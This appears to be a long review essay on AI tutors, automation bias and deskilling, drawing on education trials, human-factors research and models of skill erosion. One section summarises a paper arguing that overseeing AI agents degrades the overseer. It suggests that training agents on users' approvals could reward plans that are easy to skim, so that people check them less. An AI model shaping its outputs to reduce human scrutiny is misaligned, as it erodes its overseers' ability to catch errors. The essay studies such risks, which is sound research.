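The most favourable large trial of an AI tutor in schools comes from Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. For eight weeks, half of the classes used the company's Gemini model in about half of their lessons. Test scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the other classes (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), which would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside organisation to write and run the tests.

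Teachers introduced each lesson, had students work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a class discussion. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in only 2%. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more, so the lessons may have widened the gap between strong and weak students.

The University of Maryland randomly gave some of 30 instructors an AI study assistant for their courses. Playtech's *AI la facultate* reports that, among 1,353 students taking the same courses, final grades were 4.12 points out of 100 lower in the sections with the assistant, a statistically significant difference. Across all 2,379 students, the estimated drop was 2.88 points, which could be due to chance. About 74% of the students' requests were for answers, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on their own work.

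Students copying answers instead of learning is unlikely to fully explain the lower grades, because only 14.6% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If it had lowered grades only by harming its users, they would have had to lose an average of 28 points each, which is hard to believe. Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) reports that students with access also used the course materials less and may have gone to fewer office hours. Perhaps some felt less need for them once help was available, or perhaps the instructors in the two groups differed by chance. Students in either group could also use ChatGPT. Final grades can include coursework done with AI, so they don't cleanly measure what students can do alone.

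Several other trials found benefits from tutors that teachers or researchers had designed with care:

- *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found gains of 0.32 standard deviations on assessments that students mostly took on paper under supervision.
- In a British trial with 165 secondary school students, reported in Black Enterprise's *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer ‘Reliable’ Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), human tutors checked the AI's messages before sending them. Students later solved 66.2% of new problems, against 60.7% for students with human tutors alone.
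- *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

An AI physics tutor at Harvard also did well compared with ordinary classes. Greg Kestin, who built it, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What if AI could help students learn* (2025) that students who are just given ChatGPT for homework often do worse on tests because they use it to think for them.

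### Help that teaches and help that replaces practice

Most of these results fit the rule that an aid hinders learning when it does what the learner will later have to do alone. GPT Base solved equations for students who then had to solve equations in an exam. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, the AI could do much of the writing, but the test was about the topic, so the students lost practice at writing but gained time to learn what was tested. They might have done worse on a test of essay writing. The rule also explains why calculators could help with problem-solving.

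The rule doesn't explain all the results. In Gajos and Mamykina's study, participants who answered first did the task themselves but still didn't learn from the explanation that followed. Students using GPT Tutor did most of the work themselves but learned no more than they would have from a textbook. Keeping the learner at work seems to prevent harm, but a gain probably also requires something else, such as good feedback or a well-planned lesson.

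Students also have more to gain from an AI tutor when their alternative is a textbook rather than a good teacher. This may partly explain the result in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. It also makes the trials hard to compare, because a tool that works better than a textbook in one trial might work less well than a teacher in another.

The evidence for the rule is uneven. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the two kinds of chatbot, so their study is the strongest evidence that design matters, even though the chatbots also differed in accuracy. The comparison between people who ask for solutions and people who ask for hints is observational, since people chose which to ask for. None of these studies followed trainees for years, which would be necessary to find out whether a radiologist or programmer who trained with AI ends up permanently less able.

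### Did learners accept wrong advice?

Of these studies, only Bastani and colleagues' trial gives a useful measure of over-reliance. GPT Base raised students' scores by an estimated 36 percentage points on practice problems it always got right. On problems where it always used faulty reasoning, students with GPT Base would have scored about 9 points lower than students without AI. Simple arithmetic mistakes, which high-school students should be able to catch, lowered scores about as much as faulty reasoning did. The students seem to have copied answers without checking them.

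It is less clear whether this was over-reliance. Students without AI scored only 28% on the practice problems, while GPT Base answered correctly about half the time, and the practice scores counted towards students' grades. Like the insurance clerk who accepts every suggestion from a better aid, a student who copied everything may have been choosing the best way to get marks, even though they would have learned little. Bastani and colleagues did not report whether the students who copied the most wrong answers also learned the least, which would have directly tested a link between the two effects.

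Gajos and Mamykina could not measure whether people accepted wrong advice in their nutrition experiments, because the simulated AI was always right, although they told participants that it might not be. Shen and Tamkin planted no errors in the code their assistant wrote. In the British tutoring trial, the AI made only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. But the nutrition experiments do show that people can fail to learn from an aid that never misleads them, so never-skilling does not require accepting bad advice.

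## The argument for a shared structural cause

Someone who believes that over-reliance and deskilling are one problem can accept that skill may suffer without any bad advice, and look further upstream for the cause. On this view, the aid changes what a person's job consists of, and that change causes both effects. The argument has four premises:

1. Decision support moves a person from producing an answer to approving one.
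2. Approving an answer takes less searching and reasoning than producing one.
3. People who search less miss more of the aid's errors.
4. People who reason less get less practice, so their skill fades.

Suppose a radiologist reads 50 mammograms a day and spends four minutes on each, or 200 minutes in total. Her hospital then installs software that labels 45 of them "clear", and she starts giving those one minute each. She is now more likely to miss a cancer that the software has missed. Her reading time has also fallen to 65 minutes a day, so she gets about a third as much practice. Neither problem causes the other, since she would get less practice even if every label were right. (Technology dominance theory, which comes from accounting research, instead treats reliance itself as the cause of skill loss.)

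### Watching and taking over

Bainbridge made an early version of this argument about industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automated whatever parts of a job they could and left a human operator to watch the system and take over if it failed. She argued that only someone already controlling the process could do this properly.

Watching an automated system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

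Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. They also find it harder to remember how the plant behaves, and don't know how it has been running that day. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for how the plant was running.

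Bainbridge also reported a concern that operators were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would not have. She briefly applied the argument to computer advice too, noting that an operator who follows such advice gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

Her paper draws on earlier studies and contains no new data. It also gives the two failures different immediate causes, with attention lapsing because nothing happens and skill fading because nobody uses it. In both cases, the operator no longer controls the process. Her inattentive operator is not quite an example of automation bias. Someone who misses a fault after hours of watching a steady display has reached a human limit, whereas Skitka's students ignored correct gauges during flights of about eight minutes.

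### Out of the loop

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied why people struggle to take over when automation fails. They suggested that people may lose skill and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next). The possible reasons they listed were poor vigilance, complacency, changes in feedback, and a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

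In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a human expert's decisions. When the system failed, poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People's awareness depended greatly on how much control they had kept, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness. This supports the idea that a passive role leaves people less able to deal with a failure. But the results concern awareness and decision time, and don't show that anyone lost skill.

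*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that Endsley and Kiris were mainly writing about an information loop, not a control loop. A pilot who watches the instruments closely while the autopilot flies is inside the information loop but outside the control loop, and so gets no practice at flying by hand. "Out of the loop" can therefore describe two conditions, only one of which has to affect skill.

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four consequences of removing people from control: they fail to notice changes, trust the computer too much, lose awareness of the situation and lose manual skill. One of its examples is a 1987 crash at Detroit, where a crew tried to take off with the wing flaps wrongly set after the warning system they relied on had failed. The crew needed to check the flaps, not to use a skill they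 had lost.

Kaber and Endsley's own experiment could not test for skill loss because its trials totaled forty minutes, far too short for an established skill to fade. Thirty students cleared moving targets from a screen in four ten-minute trials, at different levels of automation. In two of the trials, the computer handed control back to them for a minute at a time.

Later research gives more support to the part of the argument about over-reliance. In 2012, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch wrote in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that few studies had systematically varied the degree of automation, with mixed results. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch and colleagues then found that people cope worse with a failure when the machine normally does more of the task. According to slides from a National Academies presentation on this work, people at higher degrees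 of automation look less at the process itself and at the data behind the machine's advice.

### Mental effort and working conditions

Psychological and organisational versions of the argument give different reasons why people who approve a system's answers would think less. In a psychological version, a ready-made answer lets people save mental effort, and the reduced effort causes both over-reliance and loss of skill. In an organisational version, the employer is responsible because it sets high targets, cuts staff or makes the tool compulsory, leaving workers without the time or freedom to think.

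Kaber and Endsley observed that designers had often automated as much as possible to reduce workload and staffing costs. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes a newer pressure called "tokenmaxxing", in which employers reward workers for using AI as much as they can, whether or not it improves the work. It argues that forced use of chatbots gradually makes workers less able to do their jobs independently. *Brainrot* (2026) cites the philosopher Avigail Ferdman's view that AI deskilling is a structural problem.

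Some workers do resist an easier job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

The two versions predict different results from the same remedy. If people are simply saving effort, persuading them to think harder should reduce both over-reliance and skill loss, even if their workload stays the same. If workload is the cause, persuasion will achieve little until the employer changes the targets. Both versions could also be partly true, since high targets may make people save effort.

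But organisational pressures need not affect over-reliance and skill equally. Suppose the hospital uses the radiologist's spare time to triple her daily list to 150 mammograms, and the software labels 135 of them "clear". At the same speeds, she now reads for 195 minutes a day, almost as long as she did without the software. She still gives each "clear" image only a minute, so she is likely to miss the software's errors. Her skill may decline less, though, if quick looks at many images are useful practice.

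Liability might increase over-reliance without affecting skill. A doctor could work through a case, disagree with the AI and follow it anyway, because a mistake would be harder to defend if she had overridden the AI. She gets all the practice of making a diagnosis, but makes a commission error if the AI is wrong. For liability to be a common cause, it would also have to discourage doctors from thinking cases through.

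### AI agents and their overseers

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi applied the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human involvement. Their paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claims that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces more material than its user can review and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users get tired and approve its requests without close attention. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests. Users also have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives, so they become worse at the work they are supposed to oversee.

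Mitchell and colleagues add that careless approval could also affect the agents. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they may reward plans that are easy to skim, which would encourage users to check even less. Mitchell and colleagues describe this feedback loop as possible but unobserved.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper presents no new data. The studies it cites give good reason to think that people approve things carelessly. But Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseeing an agent erodes the skills needed to oversee it, which they infer from research on other tasks. For example, they cite a study in which people who wrote essays with AI showed weaker connectivity between parts of the brain. We would expect this if the AI did some of the writing, whether or not those people could still write equally well alone. Tired users may also approve bad plans without having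 lost any skill, in which case rest might be enough to fix the problem.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argues more generally that the older research applies to AI because the problems come from changes in people's roles, and it makes little difference whether the machine follows hand-written rules or has learned from data. Her argument is plausible for over-reliance, which researchers have found with both kinds of machine. It is harder to assess for deskilling, because there is little direct evidence with either.

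### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They distinguish this from offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task but keeps thinking, as when an accountant uses a calculator. They also consider it broader than automation bias, because the person stops deliberating altogether rather than just making a particular error.

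The experiments used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the ball costs 5 cents. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others.

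People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Chatbot users also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people working alone.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. This figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on about half of these questions, so if it had no effect on the others, it lowered accuracy by about 27 percentage points where they used it.

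In the third experiment, some participants were paid for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants without payment or feedback. This fits the psychological version of the argument, since people seem to scrutinise an AI more when they have a reason to. But participants also learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong, so they may have rejected more of its answers because they trusted it less, not because they were thinking harder.

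These experiments are good evidence of over-reliance. They are weaker evidence that people stopped thinking, because someone who gave the chatbot's wrong answer may have considered the question and found the chatbot convincing. The experiments also did not test whether using AI had reduced people's skill, since the questions people answered without AI served only as a baseline. For deskilling, Shaw and Nave cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which they describe as showing that repeated deference can erode unaided performance, but that study did not measure how often endoscopists deferred to the AI.

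Other recent papers make a similar leap. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI for routine work rose from 19.0% to 65.2% across three surveys, and treats this as a sign of deskilling. But people who use AI more are not necessarily worse without it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) links a loss of critical engagement to a loss of expertise, and cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists' expertise eroded after early gains in productivity. If the specialists had become worse at working alone, this would support half of the argument, but it would not show that less critical engagement caused the decline.

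### When checking is harder than doing the work

One objection is that approving an answer properly can take more effort than producing one. Bainbridge thought some operators had an impossible task, because nobody can check a computer's decisions as it makes them if it considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

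Kaber and Endsley's students had a similar problem. They dealt with fewer targets when the computer helped devise the strategy and carry it out than when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer only helped carry it out. Considering a suggested plan can evidently take more time than it saves.

A defender can reply that the argument is about the checking people actually do. If a proper check takes longer than the task itself, people have more reason to skip it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites evidence that high verification demands can increase automation bias, which fits this reply.

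The reply holds for people who skip the check, but not for Ephrath's operators, who did the whole task themselves and so lost no practice. Other people may intervene too much. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* describes a laboratory experiment in which people who worked with a far more capable machine felt they contributed too little and intervened more often than necessary. Moving people into an approving role therefore doesn't guarantee they will do less, so researchers have to measure what each person does.

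### Looking at the evidence without using it

A second difficulty is that searching for evidence may not protect people from the aid's errors. In one process-control experiment, some people looked at all the relevant evidence and still followed wrong advice, which suggests that reduced search cannot explain every error.

The defender could blame reduced reasoning instead. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) interprets Endsley and Kiris's work this way. A driver who only monitors a self-driving car may see everything on the road but understand less of what is changing. On this account, the person who looked at the evidence and followed the bad advice never worked out what the evidence meant.

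If reduced reasoning causes both the missed errors and the loss of practice, the argument becomes simpler but harder to test. An eye tracker can record where a radiologist looks, but not whether she is reasoning about what she sees.

Some people may also over-rely on an AI while still reasoning a great deal. Endsley notes that people tend to start from an AI's recommendation and then gather information to confirm or reject it, which makes them prone to confirmation bias. A doctor who spends ten minutes building a case for the AI's wrong diagnosis is over-relying on it but has not saved any effort, so it is unclear why her ability to reason would fade.

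### What supervisors learn

Supervising might also build new skills. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) points out that earlier tools, such as writing and numeracy, moved human thinking towards abstraction and reasoning about reasoning. It argues that the danger comes from "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over work without rules about justification or sources.

Bainbridge's paper contains some evidence on both sides. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots reported planning in less depth with an autopilot when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them. But they reported more planning when something went wrong with the aircraft itself. Johannsen and Rouse suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots to think about other things.

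New skills don't help much if the aid fails and someone needs the old ones. A radiologist may become excellent at managing a team of AI systems, but she has still been deskilled if she has become worse at reading mammograms by herself.

The objection is stronger against the claim that both effects occur together. Checking is also a skill, and practice might make people better at it. An experienced supervisor could then become worse at producing answers but better at catching the aid's errors, so deskilling would increase while over-reliance fell.

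Whether people adapt to decision-support systems probably depends on feedback. Bainbridge argued that operators develop useful knowledge of a process only by using it and finding out how well it worked. A radiologist who wrongly approves a "clear" label may not find out for years, if ever, so she has little chance to learn from the mistake. A programmer whose approved code crashes the same afternoon has a much better chance. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because people evaluate the results of a search, but with an agent they have to authorise actions in a long plan already under way. They also think agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up.

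### Making the argument testable

If the shared cause is just that "the machine does the work", a defender can make almost any result fit. For example, they can say that calculators left students the important reasoning and that GPT Base took it away. Both explanations may be right, but they are too easy to produce after the results are known.

Proponents could improve the argument by specifying in advance which part of the work matters. For radiologists, it might be reaching their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Researchers could randomly assign radiologists to versions of the software that leave them with different amounts of this work, then measure over-reliance in the first weeks and unaided skill a year later. This would test two predictions of the argument. Radiologists who keep more of this work should do better on both measures, and two very different versions of the software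 should have similar effects if they leave radiologists with the same amount of it.

Existing experiments cover parts of this test. Endsley and Kiris studied how people's control over a task affected their awareness when the automation failed, while Bastani and colleagues varied how much help a chatbot gave and measured learning. A test of the shared cause would need to measure both awareness and learning in the same people, and to record searching and reasoning separately. If searching determines how many of the aid's errors people catch, while reasoning determines how much skill they keep, then "approving instead of producing" names two causes that often occur together.

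## Whether one effect produces the other

If over-reliance and skill loss share a cause, neither has to lead to the other. On the rival view, over-reliance erodes skill, lost skill leads to over-reliance, or both happen.

The most developed account of such a chain comes from accounting research. In the 1980s, large professional firms promoted expert systems as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise, but had almost entirely abandoned them about a decade later. Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton tried to explain why in their theory of technology dominance (1998), which also covers how such systems affect their users. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) added propositions about the mental processes involved. It was a draft of an article that Sutton and colleagues published in 2023.

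### Technology dominance, phase by phase

The theory first explains why people rely on a system. Arnold and Sutton defined reliance as taking the system's reasoning and output into account in one's own decision, so reliance need not be excessive. They proposed that beginners rely on a system more than people with moderate experience, and that people rely on it more when the task is hard. They expected experienced people facing a hard task to rely on the system more if they know it well and it seems to reason as an expert would.

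The next phase covers short-term effects on decisions. An expert system is risky when a novice uses it, because the novice has to gather and interpret the inputs and can't judge whether the output is reasonable. Experts can judge the output, so they should make better decisions when they rely on the system, provided they work through the case with it. Sutton and colleagues added that novices put their effort into operating the system instead of thinking about the decision. According to their Proposition 5c, this makes novices complacent and leads them to make errors of omission and commission.

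In the last, long-term phase, novices who keep using the system never build up the knowledge their predecessors had, and experts lose theirs. Arnold and Sutton also feared that a whole profession's knowledge might stop growing.

Three of the newer propositions explain how an expert could end up like a novice. Where a system lets experts choose when to take part in a decision, Sutton and colleagues expect those who trust it to take part less and less, and eventually to stop (6d). These "skill layoffs" erode their expertise (7c, which the text of the draft numbers 7b). As the experts approach the level of a novice, they become prone to a novice's errors (6e), including those in Proposition 5c.

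An experienced tax adviser, for example, might let her software handle routine returns, and later the difficult ones too when she is busy. After five years she no longer notices that a deduction looks wrong, so she approves it. Her automation bias comes after the loss of skill. The process doesn't have to start with over-reliance, since she may have been right to trust the software with routine returns.

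Sutton and colleagues also describe a shorter route. An expert who steps back becomes less vigilant and less aware of the case, and so may be prone to automation bias long before any skill has faded. On this route, stepping back leads to both automation bias and the loss of skill, rather than one effect causing the other.

### Which parts have researchers tested?

Researchers have most directly tested the claims about what makes people rely on decision-support systems. Hampton (2005) examined all four influences in one experiment, and Williams (2020) examined them using more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments. Sutton and colleagues report strong support for the claims in both studies, though Hampton couldn't test the influence of familiarity because all the participants felt very familiar with the system. These studies show when people use a system's advice but don't establish when they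 use it too much.

Several experiments support the claim that novices make worse decisions with expert systems. Arnold and colleagues (2004) studied insolvency decisions and found that a system made novices more biased, while experienced practitioners used it to reduce their bias. Seow (2011) had novices look for weaknesses in a company's internal controls. Novices whose system led them through a fixed list missed more of the weaknesses it had not identified than novices who had to explore for themselves. These are the omission errors that Proposition 5c predicts, but the result doesn't show that novices made them because they were busy operating the system.

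The evidence on long-term effects mostly concerns people who were still learning. McCall and colleagues (2008) taught some management accountants with a computer system that made information easy to find, and others with printed materials. The computer group did better on projects during the course. But when the researchers tested everyone weeks later without materials, the computer group had retained less and performed worse. Dowling and colleagues (2008) found that auditors from firms with highly restrictive software were worse at identifying risks by hand than auditors from other firms, though the firms may also have differed in hiring or training.

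There is much less evidence about experts. Sutton and colleagues cite an experiment by Sauer and Chavaillaz (2017) in which even fairly short breaks from a task could leave people less confident and less prepared to make decisions. Their evidence for an actual loss of expertise is one company that withdrew a tax system after a few years and found that its staff could no longer do the work. They cite no study in which experts lost skill and then accepted more wrong advice, so Proposition 6e, which would make deskilling a cause of automation bias, remains untested.

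### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, describe in detail what seems to be the same case, an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. For seven years, the firm used a program that automated fixed-asset accounting, which includes spreading the cost of long-lived property such as machinery over several years. Companies in the firm's country may report different sums for this in their accounts and their tax forms, and if the differences build up for years, their source is hard to trace. The official rules offer little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

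The firm then withdrew the program to simplify its IT systems and replaced it with a less automated one. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling to do the work without automation. One said she was unsure how to do it, and their team leader acknowledged that the team's skills had eroded. The accountants had to relearn the work on the job, which was slow.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain what happened at the accounting firm with a model of feedback loops, based on a standard pattern called "shifting the burden". In their example, a tired person can sleep better or drink coffee, which works immediately. But a person who relies on coffee pays less attention to sleep, stays tired, and comes to need more coffee. Similarly, the firm's software dealt with a difficult task immediately, but it also removed the pressure on the accountants to keep up the knowledge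 they needed to work without it.

In one model of the firm, growing reliance on decision-support software makes both workers and the organisation complacent. Workers become less aware of what the task involves, do less to maintain their competence, and assess the software's output less carefully. Their skill then erodes, possibly without them or their managers noticing.

"Complacency" has a broad meaning here, close to assuming that all is well. It covers failing to check the software's figures, which can be over-reliance, and failing to keep up one's own knowledge, which can be harmless as long as the software is right. An accountant could have forgotten how to do the work without ever approving a wrong figure. The case therefore fits the claim that using the software eroded skill better than it fits the narrower claim that over-relying on it did.

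The study draws on 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 of whom worked at the firm. The interviewers avoided the term "skill erosion" until the accountants brought it up, and they interviewed some of them again as late as 2020. But the first interviews took place after the firm had withdrawn the program, so the researchers relied on people's memories. They had no earlier test of anyone's skill. The accountants also had a heavier workload and a different program, which could have made the work feel harder even if they had forgotten nothing.

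Three of the six people listed as having fixed-asset duties had been at the firm for five years or less, so they had probably never done this work there without the software. Their difficulties might come from never having learned the skill (never-skilling) rather than from losing it.

The researchers found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally, and investigated it because skill loss had already occurred. A firm that withdrew similar software without trouble would not have attracted the same attention. The case makes it plausible that professionals can lose a complex skill through years of automation, but it can't show how often this happens.

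### Does over-reliance erode skill?

*AI as Teammate* attributes skill loss to repeated automation bias. But people also miss out on practice when they accept correct advice. Suppose an aid codes 1,000 insurance claims and gets 950 right. A clerk who accepts every suggestion makes only 50 commission errors but gets no practice on all 1,000 claims. If a warning light came on for exactly those 50 claims and she worked them out herself, her automation bias would disappear, but she would still get only 5% of the practice she had before the aid arrived.

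Over-reliance could still cause part of the loss of skill. Suppose that, without the warning light, it would be worth the clerk's time to check 200 of the 1,000 claims by working through them herself, but she does only 50. She has then lost practice on 950 claims, compared with 800 for a clerk who checks as often as she should. Over-reliance accounts for the difference of 150, about a sixth of her lost practice. With a less reliable aid, she ought to check more, so over-reliance could account for a larger share.

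*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a mathematical model of how firms maintain workers' skills, assumes that workers get less practice when the AI's advice is good. A worker loses skill when the firm leaves a task to AI and the AI works properly. Workers who are less capable than the AI can catch up by staying engaged, but the share of the gap they can close in one period is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the AI's reliability. When r rises from 90% to 99%, this product falls from 0.09 to 0.0099, so the most a worker can gain falls to about a ninth of what it was. In the model, this can happen without anyone trusting the AI too much.

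This is an assumption of the model, not a finding about real workers. The model also assumes that people who are at least as capable as the AI keep their skill, so it offers little evidence about experts who start out better than the tool.

Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments, in which the aid was always right, give some support to the idea that one effect produces the other. But failing to learn a fact is different from forgetting an established skill. Neither the Polish colonoscopy study nor the accounting case recorded how often people accepted wrong output, so they can't show whether those who over-relied most also lost the most skill.

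### Does lost skill cause over-reliance?

People with less skill tend to defer more. Jensen and colleagues (2010) found that novices relied much more than experts on a system for judging whether someone was credible. In experiments by Logg and colleagues (2019), most people preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's, but experienced professionals did not. More experienced doctors in the British prescribing study were less likely to abandon a right answer, and experience helped mammography readers resist wrong suggestions.

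But experts follow wrong advice too, as the pilots and radiologists did in earlier experiments, so low skill can't be the only cause of over-reliance. Heavier reliance by novices also doesn't show that they over-rely, since they often have good reason to follow an aid that is right more often than they are. Experts may also resist advice for reasons unrelated to skill. Those in Jensen and colleagues' study did not look up the available information about how the system worked, so they may have relied on it less because they were confident in themselves rather than because they had examined it more closely.

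A bigger problem is that comparing novices with experts doesn't show what happens when an expert loses skill. The two groups also differ in confidence, responsibilities and perhaps what drew them to the job. An expert who has lost skill may still have an expert's confidence and remember what a typical error looks like. Unlike a novice, she has also spent years watching the aid get things right. If she defers to it more than she used to, that experience could be the reason, rather than her loss of skill.

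A doctor might end up relying on a decision aid too little. Suppose she answers yes-or-no questions with an aid that is right 85% of the time, and that she and the aid make errors independently.

| Doctor's accuracy alone | How often doctor and aid disagree | Doctor is right when they disagree | Better choice when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% of cases | 61% | Keep her own answer |
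| 70% | 36% of cases | 29% | Follow the aid |

If a doctor's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and she doesn't notice, she will probably keep overriding the aid, even though she should now usually follow it. If she notices and defers to it more, she is over-relying only if she follows it even on questions where she still knows better.

A doctor whose skill has declined could also miss more of the aid's errors, even if she trusts it no more than before. She might check every answer as carefully as she used to but fail to recognise what is wrong with some of them. A supervisor would see more commission errors and might well blame automation bias, even though the doctor had not let the aid replace her own thinking.

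Much therefore depends on whether people notice that they are getting worse. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites Joyner and colleagues (2024) for the warning that they may not. The warning probably comes from a paper published the same year by Macnamara and colleagues, which *AI as Teammate* cites on skill erosion. As *AI as Teammate* summarises it, that paper builds on aviation research and treats automation bias, complacency and skill decay as three separate things. It attributes the decay to disuse, not to accepting bad advice.

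Studies of junior auditors differ on whether they recognize gaps in their own ability. Dowling and Leech (2014) found that juniors with highly structured software thought they were better auditors than their predecessors because they could complete tasks so easily, while more experienced colleagues doubted that the juniors could work without it. The junior auditors in Stensjö (2020), however, readily admitted that they didn't really understand the automated tasks they completed. Juniors may have had little skill to lose, so neither study shows whether experts notice their own decline.

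### Models of a vicious circle

In some recent models, AI use erodes skill and lost skill encourages AI use. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, imagines a large population in which each person works either alone or with AI. People who work alone earn an amount equal to their skill, which lies between 0 and 1, while people who work with AI all earn b, whatever their skill. Skill rises towards 1 while a person works alone and falls towards 0 while they use AI. Each person occasionally looks at someone else at random and is more likely to copy that person's way of working if it earns more.

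In a population of experts, AI spreads only if b exceeds 1. Giving it up is harder, because a person who stops after long use has almost no skill, so they earn very little at first and may well return to AI before their skill recovers. With the speeds of learning and copying that Lambiotte uses for most of the analysis, independent work spreads again only if b falls below 0.32. When b is between 0.32 and 1, the population can remain in either state.

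A temporary advantage for AI can leave people dependent on it after the advantage ends. Lambiotte ran simulations that started with a mostly independent population, let people occasionally switch at random, and temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as might happen if AI were briefly cheap. If people reconsider how they work about once a week, a 15-week rise had no lasting effect in any simulation, but a 17-week rise left the population dependent on AI every time. Once b fell back, AI users earned 0.6, although they could have earned close to 1 by working alone long enough to recover their skill.

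But a person can be in this trap without over-relying on AI in the usual sense. Someone with no skill earns 0.6 with AI and almost nothing on their first day without it, so AI is the better choice for that day's work. The model also doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong, so nobody in it can accept wrong advice. It shows how skill loss could lead to more use of AI, but not that it leads to automation bias.

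In the model, whether independent work can spread again from a fully dependent population depends on how quickly people relearn the skill, not on how quickly they lost it. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, which makes the trap smaller. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so real workers might escape more easily than a model with equal rates of learning and forgetting would predict.

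Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. The model assumes that AI erodes skill, so it can't provide evidence that this happens. It also assumes that AI is worth the same to everyone, which gives the least skilled workers the most reason to adopt it. If experts got more out of AI than beginners did, the link from low skill to AI adoption would be weaker.

A closely related model includes another force that works against the circle. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, assume that AI-assisted work becomes less valuable as more people produce similar things. If this effect is strong enough, the trap disappears, and people who use AI coexist with people who don't. Skill loss alone is therefore not enough to lock a population into using AI.

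Frigerio and colleagues also suggest ways to test their model. The gap in unaided skill between people who work alone and people who use AI should be large if people rarely switch between the two, and small if they switch often. Researchers could check this by combining records of people's AI use with tests of their unaided performance. They would need to test the same people repeatedly, since weaker workers may be more likely to choose AI, which would also produce a gap.

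The speed of the predicted decline is also uncertain. Frigerio and colleagues cite research implying that people lose half of an unpractised cognitive skill within weeks to months. One of their sources is the 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which may not apply well to people with decades of experience.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* applies similar mathematics to general intelligence rather than skill at a particular task. In its equations, AI can make people either more or less intelligent, depending on the values the researchers choose for four coefficients. The paper describes irreversible decline as a hypothesis, and the model can't show whether AI raises or lowers intelligence in real life.

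### A survey over six months

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* reports three surveys meant to follow students and academic staff at a German campus over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. However, 21 people took part in the first survey, 36 in the second and 23 in the third, with some dropping out and others joining, so part of the rise may reflect a change in who answered. The researchers also had no comparison group and did no statistical tests.

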